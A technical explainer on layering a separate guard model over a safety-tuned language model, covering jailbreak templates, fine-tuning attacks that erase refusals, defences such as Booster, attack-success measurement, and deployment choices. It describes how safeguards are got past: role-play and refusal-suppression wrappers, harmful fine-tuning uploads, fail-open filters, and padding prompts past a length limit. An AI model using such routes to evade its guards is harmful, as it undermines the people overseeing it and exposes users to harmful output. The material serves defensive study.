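# What a separate guard model adds to a safety-tuned language model, and what it costs

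## The two layers and the attacks they face

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chat services use such models to answer their users. The first and longest part of training does little to teach a model to refuse requests, so providers train it further on harmful requests paired with refusals. They usually also train it on human ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The result is a *safety-tuned model*. Providers do this at the *alignment stage*, before customers use the model or adapt it.

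A *guard model* is a second model that labels a request, or a request together with its answer, as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Meta built from a small language model and released for anyone to use. When an "unsafe" label is enough to block the text, the safety-tuned model and the guard together form a *hybrid stack*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that systems of this kind are increasingly studied and deployed, and that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate.

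### One request, two layers

Suppose a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, an example from Inan and colleagues. The application first sends the question to the guard, along with a written policy and an instruction to assess the user's message. The policy lists categories such as violence or criminal planning and describes what is allowed in each. The question doesn't violate the policy, so the guard outputs "safe". The application then sends the question to the safety-tuned model, which could refuse, but the question gives no reason to, so it writes a few lines about permits and state law. The application runs the guard again, this time with an instruction to assess the answer. The guard outputs "safe" again, and the user gets the answer.

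In the version that Inan and colleagues print, the model's answer is advice to steal a tiger from a zoo. The request is still harmless and gets the label "safe", but the answer gets "unsafe", with criminal planning as the category. A stack that checked only requests would have let this answer through, which is one reason to treat checking requests and checking answers as separate tasks.

The stack can stop an exchange at three points: the request check, the model's own refusal and the answer check. Every request, harmful or harmless, has to get past all three, so each adds another chance of blocking a harmless request by mistake.

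Providers do try to train the first model better, but safety training makes harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent the same plainly worded harmful requests to one safety-tuned model a hundred times each. For half of the requests, their more demanding judge found at least one harmful answer, a result they call "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". The first model also has to be both helpful and harmless with the same weights, and these aims can conflict, while the guard only has to label text. But the guard is also a trained language model that makes mistakes. It adds protection only to the extent that it catches requests the first model gets wrong, so it adds very little if both fail on the same requests.

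### Prompt attacks and fine-tuning attacks

A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attackers by what they can control. An attacker with only query access can send requests and read the answers. NIST calls such an attack a jailbreak if it aims to get round the restrictions on a model's output. This is a *prompt attack*, in which the attacker works only on the wording of the request and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

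A *fine-tuning attack* starts earlier, before the customer sends any harmful request. Many providers let customers upload a file of example requests and answers. The provider then trains its aligned model a little further on the file and hosts the result for the customer. *MetaDefense* (Jiang and Pan, 2025) studies what happens when some of the examples are harmful. In its default setup, 100 of the 1,000 examples are harmful and the rest are ordinary. The provider runs the training job in good faith, and the customer then sends harmful requests to a model that has partly unlearned how to refuse.

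According to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), the provider runs the expensive RLHF step once, before the customer fine-tunes the model, and implicitly assumes that refusals will survive. That assumption is poor, because a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to remove a model's refusals, according to Lee (2026) in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. Customers can also cause this damage unintentionally. They may upload harmful examples without knowing it, and the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes datasets with no explicitly harmful content that erode safety to a comparable degree.

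Careful testing before release and removing harmful examples from the uploaded file are both weak defences. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), three differently defended models all refused every harmful prompt before fine-tuning and differed only afterwards, so a release test would not have revealed the difference. Harmful examples can also be hard to find in the file. The same survey cites attacks built from examples that look innocent one at a time, and *Booster* (2024), which proposes safety training meant to withstand fine-tuning, assumes that the provider cannot separate the harmful examples from the rest.

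A separate guard model is attractive here because the customer's training job changes the answering model's weights but not the guard's, which are never trained on the customer's data. NIST defines fine-tuning circumvention as the removal of refusal behaviour or other "model-level" safety measures, and a separate guard is not a model-level measure in that sense.

Fine-tuning seems to damage mostly the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. Lee found that harmful and harmless prompts remain separable inside the model after the attack. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found the same in three code-writing models: simple classifiers trained on the models' later layers still told the two kinds of request apart almost perfectly, while the models complied with most harmful requests. This work trained a new classifier for each version of the model, so the result shows that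 the information is still there, but not that the original safety mechanism is intact. In a stack, ordinary program code performs the step from recognition to refusal, so uploaded training examples cannot remove it. But the finding also suggests that a defence inside the answering model might only need to reconnect recognition to refusal.

The guard helps only while the provider runs it, and someone who holds the weights can run the model without it. The guard is also still vulnerable to prompt attacks. A customer who has removed the model's refusals can focus entirely on finding wording that gets past the guard.

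Readers of the evidence first need to know which threat each result concerns. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of attacks and defences, explicitly assumes that the attacker cannot fine-tune the model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tests combinations of defences, but only against single prompts sent to models whose weights the attacker can neither inspect nor change. Good results in either paper are therefore weak evidence about a model that a customer has fine-tuned.

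### Attack templates, seen and unseen

Attackers seldom write every prompt from scratch. An *attack template* is a fixed wrapping of text into which any harmful request will fit. Jiang and Pan use four, and NIST's general descriptions cover the last three:

- A direct request has no wrapping; the harmful request stands alone.
- Prefix injection tells the model to open its answer with words of agreement, so that the rest is more likely to follow suit.
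- Refusal suppression tells the model not to use the language of refusal.
- Role play gives the model a persona whose character conflicts with its safety training.

NIST groups the three kinds of wrapped attack under competing objectives, because each makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. There are many other kinds. One family uses text the model can decode but its safety training did not cover, such as unusual encodings or less common languages.

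A template is *seen* if it occurred in the defence's training data and *unseen* if it did not. In Jiang and Pan's experiments, the alignment data contains only direct requests, so the other three templates are unseen, although all of them have been public knowledge for years. Whether a template is unseen therefore depends on the particular defence, not on how new the template is. A stack has two training sets, so a role-play frame might be missing from the answering model's alignment data but well represented in the guard's, or the reverse.

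In the fine-tuning case, the harmful examples in Jiang and Pan's uploaded files are also wrapped in the unseen template. By the time the attacker asks anything, the answering model has already been trained to comply with requests in that template. The template is unseen only during the alignment stage, so the test is much harder than "unseen" suggests.

As providers retrain their models, safety training also comes to cover templates it once missed. Luo and Han found that well-known persona prompts were less effective than the harmful request alone on two of the more advanced models they tested. They think this is probably because newer safety training covers those personas.

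### Counting failures

In an invented example, a safety-tuned model receives 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. On its own, it gives a harmful answer to 30 of the harmful requests, so its *attack success rate* (ASR) is 30%. When a guard model is added, it blocks 18 of those 30 exchanges. The other 12 harmful answers still reach the user, so the *residual ASR*, the rate with every layer in place, is 12%.

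Suppose the model refuses 4 of the 100 harmless requests and the guard blocks 3 others that the model would have answered properly. The stack's *false refusal rate* is 7%, and the guard adds 3 of those percentage points. Neither rate means much without the other, because a stack that blocks everything has a residual ASR of zero.

The guard may well have flagged most of the other 70 harmful requests too. That would look impressive in a test of the guard alone, but it would change nothing for the user, because the model had already handled those requests.

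False refusal rates are harder to find in the literature than attack success rates. Luo and Han measure performance on harmless requests by how often another model prefers the defended system's answers to a reference model's, and Jiang and Pan mainly use accuracy on the customer's own task. Both measures are useful, but neither counts refusals. When a study does count them, the figure depends on which harmless requests it uses. Some test sets consist of requests deliberately chosen to resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and a system will wrongly refuse more of those than of ordinary requests.

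### Why attack success rates do not form one ranking

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make a strong case that most comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) across papers are unsound. An ASR depends on the whole procedure used to measure it, and these procedures differ in at least three ways that can outweigh any difference between defences.

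**The number of tries.** Luo and Han's section on metrics sets out the variants. Let $D$ be the set of harmful requests, and let $I(Q_{d,n})$ equal 1 if the judge counts attempt $n$ on request $d$ as a success and 0 otherwise. With $N$ attempts per request, one can report an average over attempts or the share of requests that fell at least once:

$$ASR_{avg} = \frac{\sum_{d}\sum_{n} I(Q_{d,n})}{|D| \cdot N} \qquad ASR_{@N} = \frac{\sum_{d}\max_{n} I(Q_{d,n})}{|D|}$$

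Suppose an attack tries each of 100 requests five times and succeeds exactly once on 40 of them. From the same log, the first formula gives 40/500, or 8%, and the second gives 40%. A third variant counts a request as a success if any of several different attacks succeeds on it. Luo and Han's measure combines the second and third under a fixed query budget, which in their experiments ranges from 5 to 80 queries per request depending on the type of attack.

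The second number rises automatically with more tries. If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, so a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. Chouldechova and colleagues show how this misleads in practice. An earlier paper concluded that its new attack was more effective than an established one by comparing a score of 0.89, based on the best of 392 responses per request, with a score of 0.31, based on a single response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, with no attack, 50 times each under a very random sampling setting. They got an ASR of 0.83 against Llama 2 7B Chat, close to the 0.88 that another study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges.

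**The judge.** At this scale, a program nearly always decides whether an answer is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same attacks with three judges. For an attack that translates requests into less common languages, the success rate was 96.0% with a judge that only checks for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Part of the explanation is that many of the "successful" answers just translated the request back into English. We can't correct for such differences by assuming that some judges are strict and others lenient. On an attack built around nested fiction, the third judge, a trained classifier, found no successes, while the language model found a success rate of 37.3%.

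Even a single judge with constant accuracy can mislead. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$E(ASR) = TPR \cdot \alpha + FPR \cdot (1-\alpha)$$

where $TPR$ is the share of real successes that the judge catches and $FPR$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues take two systems that are equally unsafe, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates come out at 0.46 and 0.60. Working backwards, that requires a $TPR$ of 0.76 and an $FPR$ of 0.16 on the first system, against 0.90 and 0.30 on the second, which is not a far-fetched difference if the two systems write in different styles.

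Some requests labelled "harmful" in test sets are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about how to use dating apps for adults in a published set of 160 requests. Of the ten requests in its political activity category, they judged that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two did not violate it. Answering harmless requests raises a model's attack success rate (ASR) without making the model unsafe.

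An attack's success rate also depends on its settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes that studies report how much higher the rate is at the attack's best setting than on average across settings, and what share of requests succeed under at least one of the settings tried. A defender probably cares more about the second measure, since a real attacker can also try multiple settings.

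The two studies that cover stacks in most detail use largely different test setups. Jiang and Pan query fine-tuned models and score the output with a moderation model. Luo and Han query unmodified models, with a different set of 100 requests, a different judge and a stated query budget. Because of these differences, a residual ASR of 20% in one study and 10% in the other would not show that the second stack is safer.

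Comparisons within a study are more reliable, provided that the requests, the judge and the number of tries stay the same with the guard on and off. The judge still needs to be checked on the guarded system's output, because a system that blocks an answer usually returns a stock notice instead. A judge that searches for a list of refusal phrases will count that notice as a successful attack if its wording is not on the list.

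## Choosing the safety training and the guard model

Jiang and Pan's hybrid stack combines two published parts, the safety-training method Booster and the original 2023 Llama Guard. Booster changes how the provider trains the answering model, so that harmful examples in a customer's fine-tuning file weaken its refusals less. Llama Guard doesn't change the answering model, so a builder can replace either part without redoing the other. But only someone who runs the alignment stage can use Booster. A company that rents a finished model gets the provider's choice of safety training and can choose only the guard.

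### How Booster works

In training, a *loss* is a number that measures how badly the model predicts the text of an example, and each training step moves the weights slightly in a direction that lowers it. Plain supervised safety training uses a single loss, computed on harmful requests paired with refusals. *Booster* needs a second dataset in which harmful requests come with harmful answers. The provider uses it to simulate, during the alignment stage, what a customer's harmful upload would later do to the model. The training objective is

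$$\min_{w}\; f(w) + \lambda\left(h(w) - h\left(w - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right)$$

Here $w$ is the model's weights, $f(w)$ is the loss on the refusals, and $h(w)$ is the loss on the harmful answers. A low $h$ means the model predicts harmful answers well. The gradient $\nabla h(w)$ points in the direction in which a small change to the weights raises $h$ fastest, so training on harmful data would step the opposite way. Dividing the gradient by its length keeps only the direction, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The large bracket is the amount by which one harmful step would lower the harmful loss, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes that amount.

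As a toy example, suppose the model has a single weight $w$ and its harmful loss is $h(w) = w^2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the weight at 2, the simulated step reduces the harmful loss from 4.00 to 3.61, a drop of 0.39. With the weight at 1, the same step reduces it from 1.00 to 0.81, a drop of 0.19. If both weights produced equally good refusals, Booster would favor the weight of 1.

One update takes three gradient computations:

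1. The training program draws a batch of refusals and computes $\nabla f(w)$.
2. It draws a batch of harmful answers and computes $\nabla h(w)$.
3. It moves the weights temporarily to $w' = w - \alpha \nabla h(w)/\|\nabla h(w)\|$ and computes the harmful gradient again on the same batch.

It then goes back to the original weights and takes the real step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\left(\nabla f(w) + \lambda\left(\nabla h(w) - \nabla h(w')\right)\right)$$

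In the toy example, the two harmful gradients at a weight of 2 are 4.0 and 3.8. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty contributes $5 \times 0.2 = 1$ to the update, which pushes the weight down towards the flatter part of the curve.

This formula is an approximation because it ignores how the simulated step changes with $w$. Including that effect would require second derivatives, which take a great deal of computation for a model with billions of weights. The approximation should lose little when $\alpha$ is small, because the penalty is then roughly $\alpha\|\nabla h(w)\|$, and the difference between the two harmful gradients is already close to the gradient of that expression. In effect, Booster searches for weights that give good refusals and at which the harmful loss is nearly flat.

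The toy weight that Booster selects also has the lower harmful loss, and the same was true in the real measurements. At the start of the customer's fine-tuning, the Booster model had a lower harmful loss than a plainly trained one, meaning it was better at predicting harmful answers. Its loss then fell slowly, while the plain model's fell fast and was well below it after 2,000 steps. Booster therefore makes the refusals harder to train away, but it doesn't seem to remove the model's ability to predict harmful answers.

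The penalty covers only one step, but a real fine-tuning job takes many. The paper's default job takes 2,000 steps (1,000 examples in batches of 10, with 20 passes over the data). The objective doesn't guarantee that the loss stays flat that far from the starting point, and the paper reports that protection weakens as the share of harmful examples rises. The objective also has no term for how a request is worded. If the alignment data contains only direct requests, any resistance to role-play framing has to come from generalisation or from the guard.

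### Settings and costs

Booster's defaults are $\lambda = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, but they may not carry over to another model. The attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning was 31.8% with the penalty switched off ($\alpha = 0$), 8.3% at the default, and 72.4% at $\alpha = 0.5$, so a badly tuned penalty was much worse than none. Accuracy on the customer's task barely changed between these settings, so the usual quality checks would not reveal the mistake. The provider has to run its own simulated fine-tuning attack to find out whether the settings work.

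The number of harmful examples is less of a problem. Fifty brought the rate down to about 5%, while twenty left it at 54%. But these examples came from the same distribution as the harmful ones in the simulated customer files, so fifty might not be enough against a customer whose examples look different.

Alignment took 1.86 hours on the paper's hardware, compared with 0.54 hours for plain supervised training, and used about 8.5 GB more memory. The provider aligns the model only once, and later fine-tuning jobs take no longer than before.

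### Plain training, Vaccine and RepNoise

When $\lambda = 0$, Booster reduces to plain supervised safety training. More of this training doesn't seem to help against fine-tuning attacks. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) gave a chat model extra training on refusals to 10,000 harmful questions and found no added resistance.

Vaccine, an earlier method from the same group as Booster, works on the model's *hidden embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside each layer. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) observed in *Vaccine* that fine-tuning on harmful data shifts the embeddings of the original safety examples, and that more harmful data shifts them further. At each training step, Vaccine finds the shift of limited size that would damage the refusals most, then adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses despite that shift. This takes two gradient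 computations per step. The safety examples only need to contain refusals, so the provider doesn't have to collect harmful answers.

Rosati and colleagues propose RepNoise, a method meant to work even when the attacker has the weights, whereas Booster and Vaccine both assume that the provider runs the fine-tuning job and hosts the result. The RepNoise loss has three parts: one preserves performance on harmless text, one raises the loss on harmful answers, and one pushes the internal representations of harmful text towards random noise. This is meant to remove the information that an attacker would need to recover.

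It is hard to say which of these a provider should use, because each paper finds its own method best. Rosati and colleagues found that RepNoise was the only defence that consistently resisted their attacks, whereas *Booster* found it barely better than plain training. The two papers use different versions of Llama 2 and different attacks. Jiang and Pan, who developed none of the three methods, found Booster the strongest on one of their models, but on another it did worse than plain supervised training under every template. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that defences at this stage may share limits against adaptive attackers.

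There is also no good case yet for combining Vaccine and Booster. *Booster* reports that adding Vaccine to its method lowered the attack success rate by about 4 percentage points on average, but also slightly lowered accuracy. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, the model trained with Booster alone refused 50% of harmful prompts after the attack, and the model trained with both methods refused 20%. That test used ten prompts and one run per method, and the difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence either way. Researchers have also proposed newer methods, such as the one in *Antibody* (2026), which still uses Vaccine and Booster as baselines. A provider that controls the alignment stage could reasonably start with Booster if it compares the result with plain training on its own model.

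### How Llama Guard reaches a label

Llama Guard's input contains the instruction, the policy and the conversation from the tiger example, plus a description of the output format. The 2023 policy has six numbered categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning.

The guard writes its label first and puts the codes of any violated categories on a second line. Like any language model, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or piece of a word, and "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens. The application can therefore read off a score from the first one:

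$$s = P(\text{first token} = \text{“unsafe”} \mid \text{policy, instruction, conversation})$$

It then blocks the exchange if $s$ is at or above a threshold $\tau$. If the guard gives a request a score of 0.35, an application that uses the more likely word gets "safe" and lets the request through, but one that uses $\tau = 0.3$ blocks it. A lower threshold catches more harmful text and also blocks more harmless text. The builder should choose the threshold using labelled examples from the actual service, since a score of 0.35 does not necessarily mean that 35% of such requests are harmful. Requests and answers can have different thresholds. The builder can get a score for a single category by putting only that category in the policy, though this takes one run of the guard per category.

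Inan and colleagues trained the guard to take into account the policy given in its prompt. In some training examples they removed policy categories that the text did not violate, which left the label unchanged. In others they removed the violated categories and changed the label to "safe". The training data therefore included the same kind of text labelled unsafe under one policy and safe under another. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the guard could not memorise them.

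Changing the policy in the prompt improved the guard's performance modestly. Inan and colleagues tested the guard on a dataset that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy, using a measure that summarises performance over all thresholds, where 1 is a perfect score. The guard scored 0.837 with its original policy, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and 0.872 when the prompt also included two to four examples per category. The guard's labels seem to depend mostly on its training data, so a builder who rewrites the policy should test whether the labels change as intended.

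The training data was small and uneven. Meta's red team, a group that tests models by trying to make them misbehave, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, a quarter of which went to evaluation. Criminal planning accounts for 3,915 of the prompts, weapons for 166 and self-harm for 89. Inan and colleagues also warn that the fine-tuning data was all in English and that the guard, because it is a language model, may follow instructions hidden in the text it judges.

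### Later versions of Llama Guard

The 2023 guard is built on Llama 2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and later versions are built on Meta's newer models. Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 has text versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the larger one is built on Llama 3.1 8B, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). Microsoft's catalogue page for *Llama Guard 3 8B* lists 14 categories, eight languages, and support for checking a model's use of search and code tools. The page describes the same method of reading a score from the first token and applying a threshold. A separate version with 11 billion parameters also accepts images.

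Llama Guard 4 combines the text and image versions in one model with 12 billion parameters. According to its model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta cut it down from Llama 4 Scout, a larger model made of many specialised sub-networks, and then trained it to classify content for safety. It accepts several images at once and runs on a single GPU. It appears to be the newest version, since *BELLS-O* (2026), a June comparison of supervision systems, includes it as Meta's full-size guard, and *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an August benchmark, includes versions 1 to 4 and no successor.

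Wu and colleagues compare guards by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged text that is unsafe with the share of unsafe text that the guard flags. The original Llama Guard scored far below the later full-size versions, but version 4 scored below the 8-billion-parameter version 3 on both requests and answers. A builder who doesn't need images therefore has little reason to choose version 4 just because it is the latest. Jiang and Pan cite only the 2023 Llama Guard paper. Their stack shows what a guard of that kind can add, but given the first version's low score, it may understate what a current guard would add.

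### Other guard models

*ExpGuard* lists three core tasks for WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters: labeling harmful requests, harmful answers, and refusals. The refusal labels are useful for measuring a stack, because the builder can use them to count how often the answering model refuses harmless requests. WildGuard's training data is also public, so others can reuse it.

Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The range suits a builder who wants to try a small guard first and move to a larger one in the same family if it misses too much.

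One advantage of IBM's Granite Guardian is its permissive licence, Apache 2.0. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), which trains small guards for ordinary processors, mentions that licence. It also explains that existing guards could not be ranked against its own because they follow different category schemes, so a shared test set would penalise some of them for applying their own policy correctly.

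OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and reasons about it before giving a verdict. It has 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion per token, and the builder can set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high. *FinVault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in finance, gave it a policy with six financial categories, including unauthorised operations and exposure of sensitive data. The guard returned its reasoning, a verdict and a list of the violated rules. It is probably the first guard to try if the policy is unusual or changes often, though it has to produce much more text than a one-word verdict.

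A general-purpose model or a hosted moderation service can also serve as the guard. *BELLS-O* tests both alongside dedicated guards, including general-purpose models from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Inan and colleagues objected to the hosted services available in 2023, partly because they enforced fixed policies and customers could not retrain them.

### Matching the guard to the service

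The builder should start with the policy, because every guard comes with someone else's definition of harmful content. The categories of Llama Guard 3 and 4 follow a scheme from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Category S6 covers answers that contain specialised financial, medical or legal advice. A general chatbot might reasonably block those, but a medical assistant gives them routinely, so its builder would have to remove or rewrite the category and check that the guard applies the change. Other categories require knowledge that a guard may not have. The defamation category covers statements that are "verifiably false", and the elections category covers factual errors about when and how to vote. A guard whose knowledge ends with its training data cannot reliably judge next month's polling dates.

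The builder also needs to check which languages the guard model supports. Mozilla.ai's documentation lists eight for Llama Guard 3 (English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai), and Meta refers to the same list for version 4. Chinese isn't on the list, and in Wu and colleagues' test, version 4 had an F1 score of about 69 on English requests and 57 on Chinese ones. But the 8-billion-parameter version 3 scored about 73 on both, so a guard model doesn't always do worse in an unlisted language, and the builder has to test it.

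A guard that judges requests well can be much weaker on answers. In the same test, WildGuard scored 86 on requests, 70 on final answers and 60 on reasoning traces, the intermediate text that some models write before they answer. These traces can be harmful even when the answer is not. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a model described ways to hide mace from airport security in its reasoning, then refused to explain this in its answer. A service that shows this reasoning to users has to check it as well. Among the tested guards, YuFeng-XGuard did best on both traces and answers, while PolyGuard did best on requests. Both have 8 billion parameters.

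These scores are useful for shortlisting guards but aren't enough to choose one. Three language models assigned the labels by majority vote, and one of them is a Qwen model, which could favour Qwen3Guard. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, so part of a guard's score might come from detecting differences in style rather than harm.

A larger guard seems to help more with answers than with requests. Qwen3Guard's score on requests rose from 85 with 0.6 billion parameters to 88 with 8 billion, while PolyGuard's score on answers rose from 69 with 0.5 billion to 84 with 8 billion. This suggests using a small guard for requests and a larger one for answers, if the service can run two. Training matters as well as size, since the smallest Qwen3Guard beat every version of Llama Guard on both tasks.

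Licences can rule out a guard before any testing starts. The Llama 4 licence lets a company use, modify and redistribute Llama Guard 4 for free, but a company that builds it into a product it makes available must display "Built with Llama". Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need a separate licence. The licence terms for the image version of Llama Guard 3, on Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* page, grant no rights to individuals or companies based in the European Union, although people there may use products that contain it. A European builder considering Llama Guard 4, which also accepts images, should read the acceptable use policy incorporated in its licence.

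Open weights also let the builder retrain the guard when changes to the policy text are not enough. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on a dataset of real chats labelled under a different definition of harm. With a fifth of the training data, it did about as well as plain Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on all of it. Other developers have since made a defensive and a permissive variant of Llama Guard by training it further on a separate safety dataset. A team with a few thousand labelled exchanges from its own service could also retrain the guard. The team would then have to choose the threshold again, because a retrained guard produces different scores.

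## Connecting the guard to the model

A guard model only outputs a label. The application code determines which text the guard reads, what the user waits for, and what happens when no label comes back. Two teams using the same guard and the same safety-tuned model could therefore get quite different protection.

### Where to check

Stopping an exchange at the request check uses the least compute, because a blocked request never reaches the answering model. It is also the only check that runs before the model does anything, which matters most if the model is an *agent*, meaning it can call tools to do things like send an email or move money. The drawback is that the guard classifies the request before there is a response to check, so it will block some requests that the model would have handled safely.

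The guard may also get only part of the conversation. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a 2024 documentation page for the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, explains that the filter looks for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm in the latest user message. A harmful request spread over several messages could therefore get past it if no single message looks harmful. A separate, optional check looks for hidden instructions in documents inside a prompt, but only if the developer marks where each document begins and ends.

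Checking the answer gives a guard better evidence than checking the request, because the answer is what the model actually wrote. If a request framed as role-play gets past both the request check and the model's own training, the answer may still be recognisably harmful. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a single guard model that checks both requests and final answers for Uber's customer-facing agents, with separate lists of allowed and blocked behaviour for each. Neither check covers the tool calls in between, so the answer check could block a message confirming a money transfer only after the agent had made the transfer.

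The simplest way to check an answer is to run the guard once the answer is finished. *Trust The Typical* (2026) describes this as a drop-in step after any serving system, particularly suited to batch jobs and later audits. In a chat, the user sees nothing until the model has finished. Many chat services stream their answers instead, so the guard has to check incomplete text.

An application that streams text can't recall what it has already sent, so it has to check each chunk before releasing it (Frost, 2026, *Withholding the Completing Chunk*). This is awkward even for a simple word filter. If the text so far ends in "cat", the filter finds the word "cat", but the next chunk might turn it into "cats". Frost's filter blocks anyway, based on the text so far. In 101,653 test cases with the text split in different ways, its decision always matched that of a fresh scan of all the text up to that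 point. This result is about fixed patterns, though. A guard model has less context early in an answer, and its label can change as the answer grows.

Builders therefore have to choose how much text to hold back. Frost reviews SentGuard, which releases a sentence at a time, and a streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which labels every token. Smaller pieces reach the user sooner but give the guard less text to judge. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a guard meant to compensate by estimating how harmful the likely continuation would be.

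### What the user waits for

Uber's request check always finishes before the agent starts. With a chatbot that only writes text, the application could instead start the guard and the model at the same time, hold back the model's output, and discard it if the guard labels the request "unsafe". The user would then wait only for the slower of the two, but the provider would pay for some text that nobody reads. This would be a bad idea for an agent, because its tools might run before the label arrives.

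During streaming, the guard can check one piece of text while the model writes the next. According to *Predict, Don't React*, if the guard is slower than the model, text appears after an initial delay and then at roughly the guard's speed. A guard that explains its labels can output the label first, as the one in *Protect* (2025) does, so the application can act on the label immediately and log the explanation when it arrives.

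A third arrangement releases text without waiting for the guard. Microsoft calls its version an asynchronous filter and warns that the faster streaming can reduce safety. The filter can still cut an answer short, but the user may already have read the harmful part. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page, describes text that arrives slowly and in big chunks, and passes on users' reports that switching to the asynchronous filter fixes the problem. Developers who switch for this reason also make the filter less able to keep harmful text from users.

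### When to block, and what to do if the guard fails

In the usual design, any check can block and no check can overrule another. With $s_{\text{req}}$ and $s_{\text{ans}}$ as the guard's scores for the request and the answer, and a threshold $\tau$ for each, the rule is

$$\text{release the answer} \iff s_{\text{req}} < \tau_{\text{req}} \;\text{ and }\; s_{\text{ans}} < \tau_{\text{ans}}$$

The model's own refusal doesn't need a separate rule, because it goes through the answer check like any other answer and reaches the user. A builder could instead block only when both checks flag the exchange. That would cause fewer false refusals, but the answer check could no longer stop a harmful answer to a harmless-looking request, such as the advice on stealing a tiger.

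Hosted services often replace the numerical threshold with levels. Microsoft's filter grades text as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and customers choose the lowest level to block, with separate settings for requests and answers.

Some messages contain both a legitimate request and a forbidden one, and the product team has to decide how to handle them. Pal and colleagues found that their guard blocked 92.2% of such messages. If blocking them is right, the guard wrongly blocks 3.6% of legitimate messages in their test. If the service should answer the legitimate part, the same labels give a rate of 17.1%.

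The guard will also sometimes fail to return a result. Microsoft's 2024 documentation describes a filter that *fails open*, meaning that if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without it. The response still carries the normal success code, 200, and the only sign of the failure is an error message in the filter results. An application that checks only the status code would show unfiltered text as if it had passed.

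The alternative is to *fail closed* and withhold anything without a verdict. Uber's system does this for prompts over 4,096 tokens, rejecting them before they reach the guard. These prompts made up 2.1% of a sample of 23,738 production prompts. If the application treats every rejection as a block, the length limit may stop more legitimate traffic than the guard's own mistakes, which Uber puts at under 1%. Letting long prompts skip the check would be worse, because anyone could then evade the guard by padding a prompt past the limit.

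A reasonable compromise for a chatbot is to let a request through when the request check times out, as long as the answer check still runs and fails closed. An agent with tools should probably fail closed on both checks.

### Two requests, step by step

In this invented example, the request threshold is 0.5 and the answer threshold is 0.4. A parent asks how much paracetamol would be dangerous for a 20-kilogram child. The guard scores the question 0.35 because it mentions a child and an overdose, but that is still under the threshold, so the model explains the dose limit and says when to call a poison centre. The guard scores the answer 0.05, so the parent receives it, and the application logs both scores.

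Another user asks for an email that would trick bank customers into giving up their passwords, and says it is a prop for a novel. The guard scores this request 0.30, lower than the parent's question, so any request threshold that blocked it would also block the parent. The fictional framing also keeps the model from refusing, and it writes a convincing email. The guard then scores the answer 0.85, because the email would work just as well outside the novel. The application discards the email, shows a stock notice and logs the block.

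An application built on Microsoft's filter has to handle two signals. A blocked request returns a 400 error, while a blocked answer returns a normal response marked "content_filter", usually with no text but occasionally with part of the answer. During streaming, part of the answer may already be on the screen, so the application has to show users why it stopped. A newer Microsoft page still describes classifiers on both the prompt and the answer.

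### NVIDIA's research assistant

In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) added a guard to NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant. The assistant takes a topic from a user, writes search queries, summarises the sources it finds, revises the summary and formats a final report.

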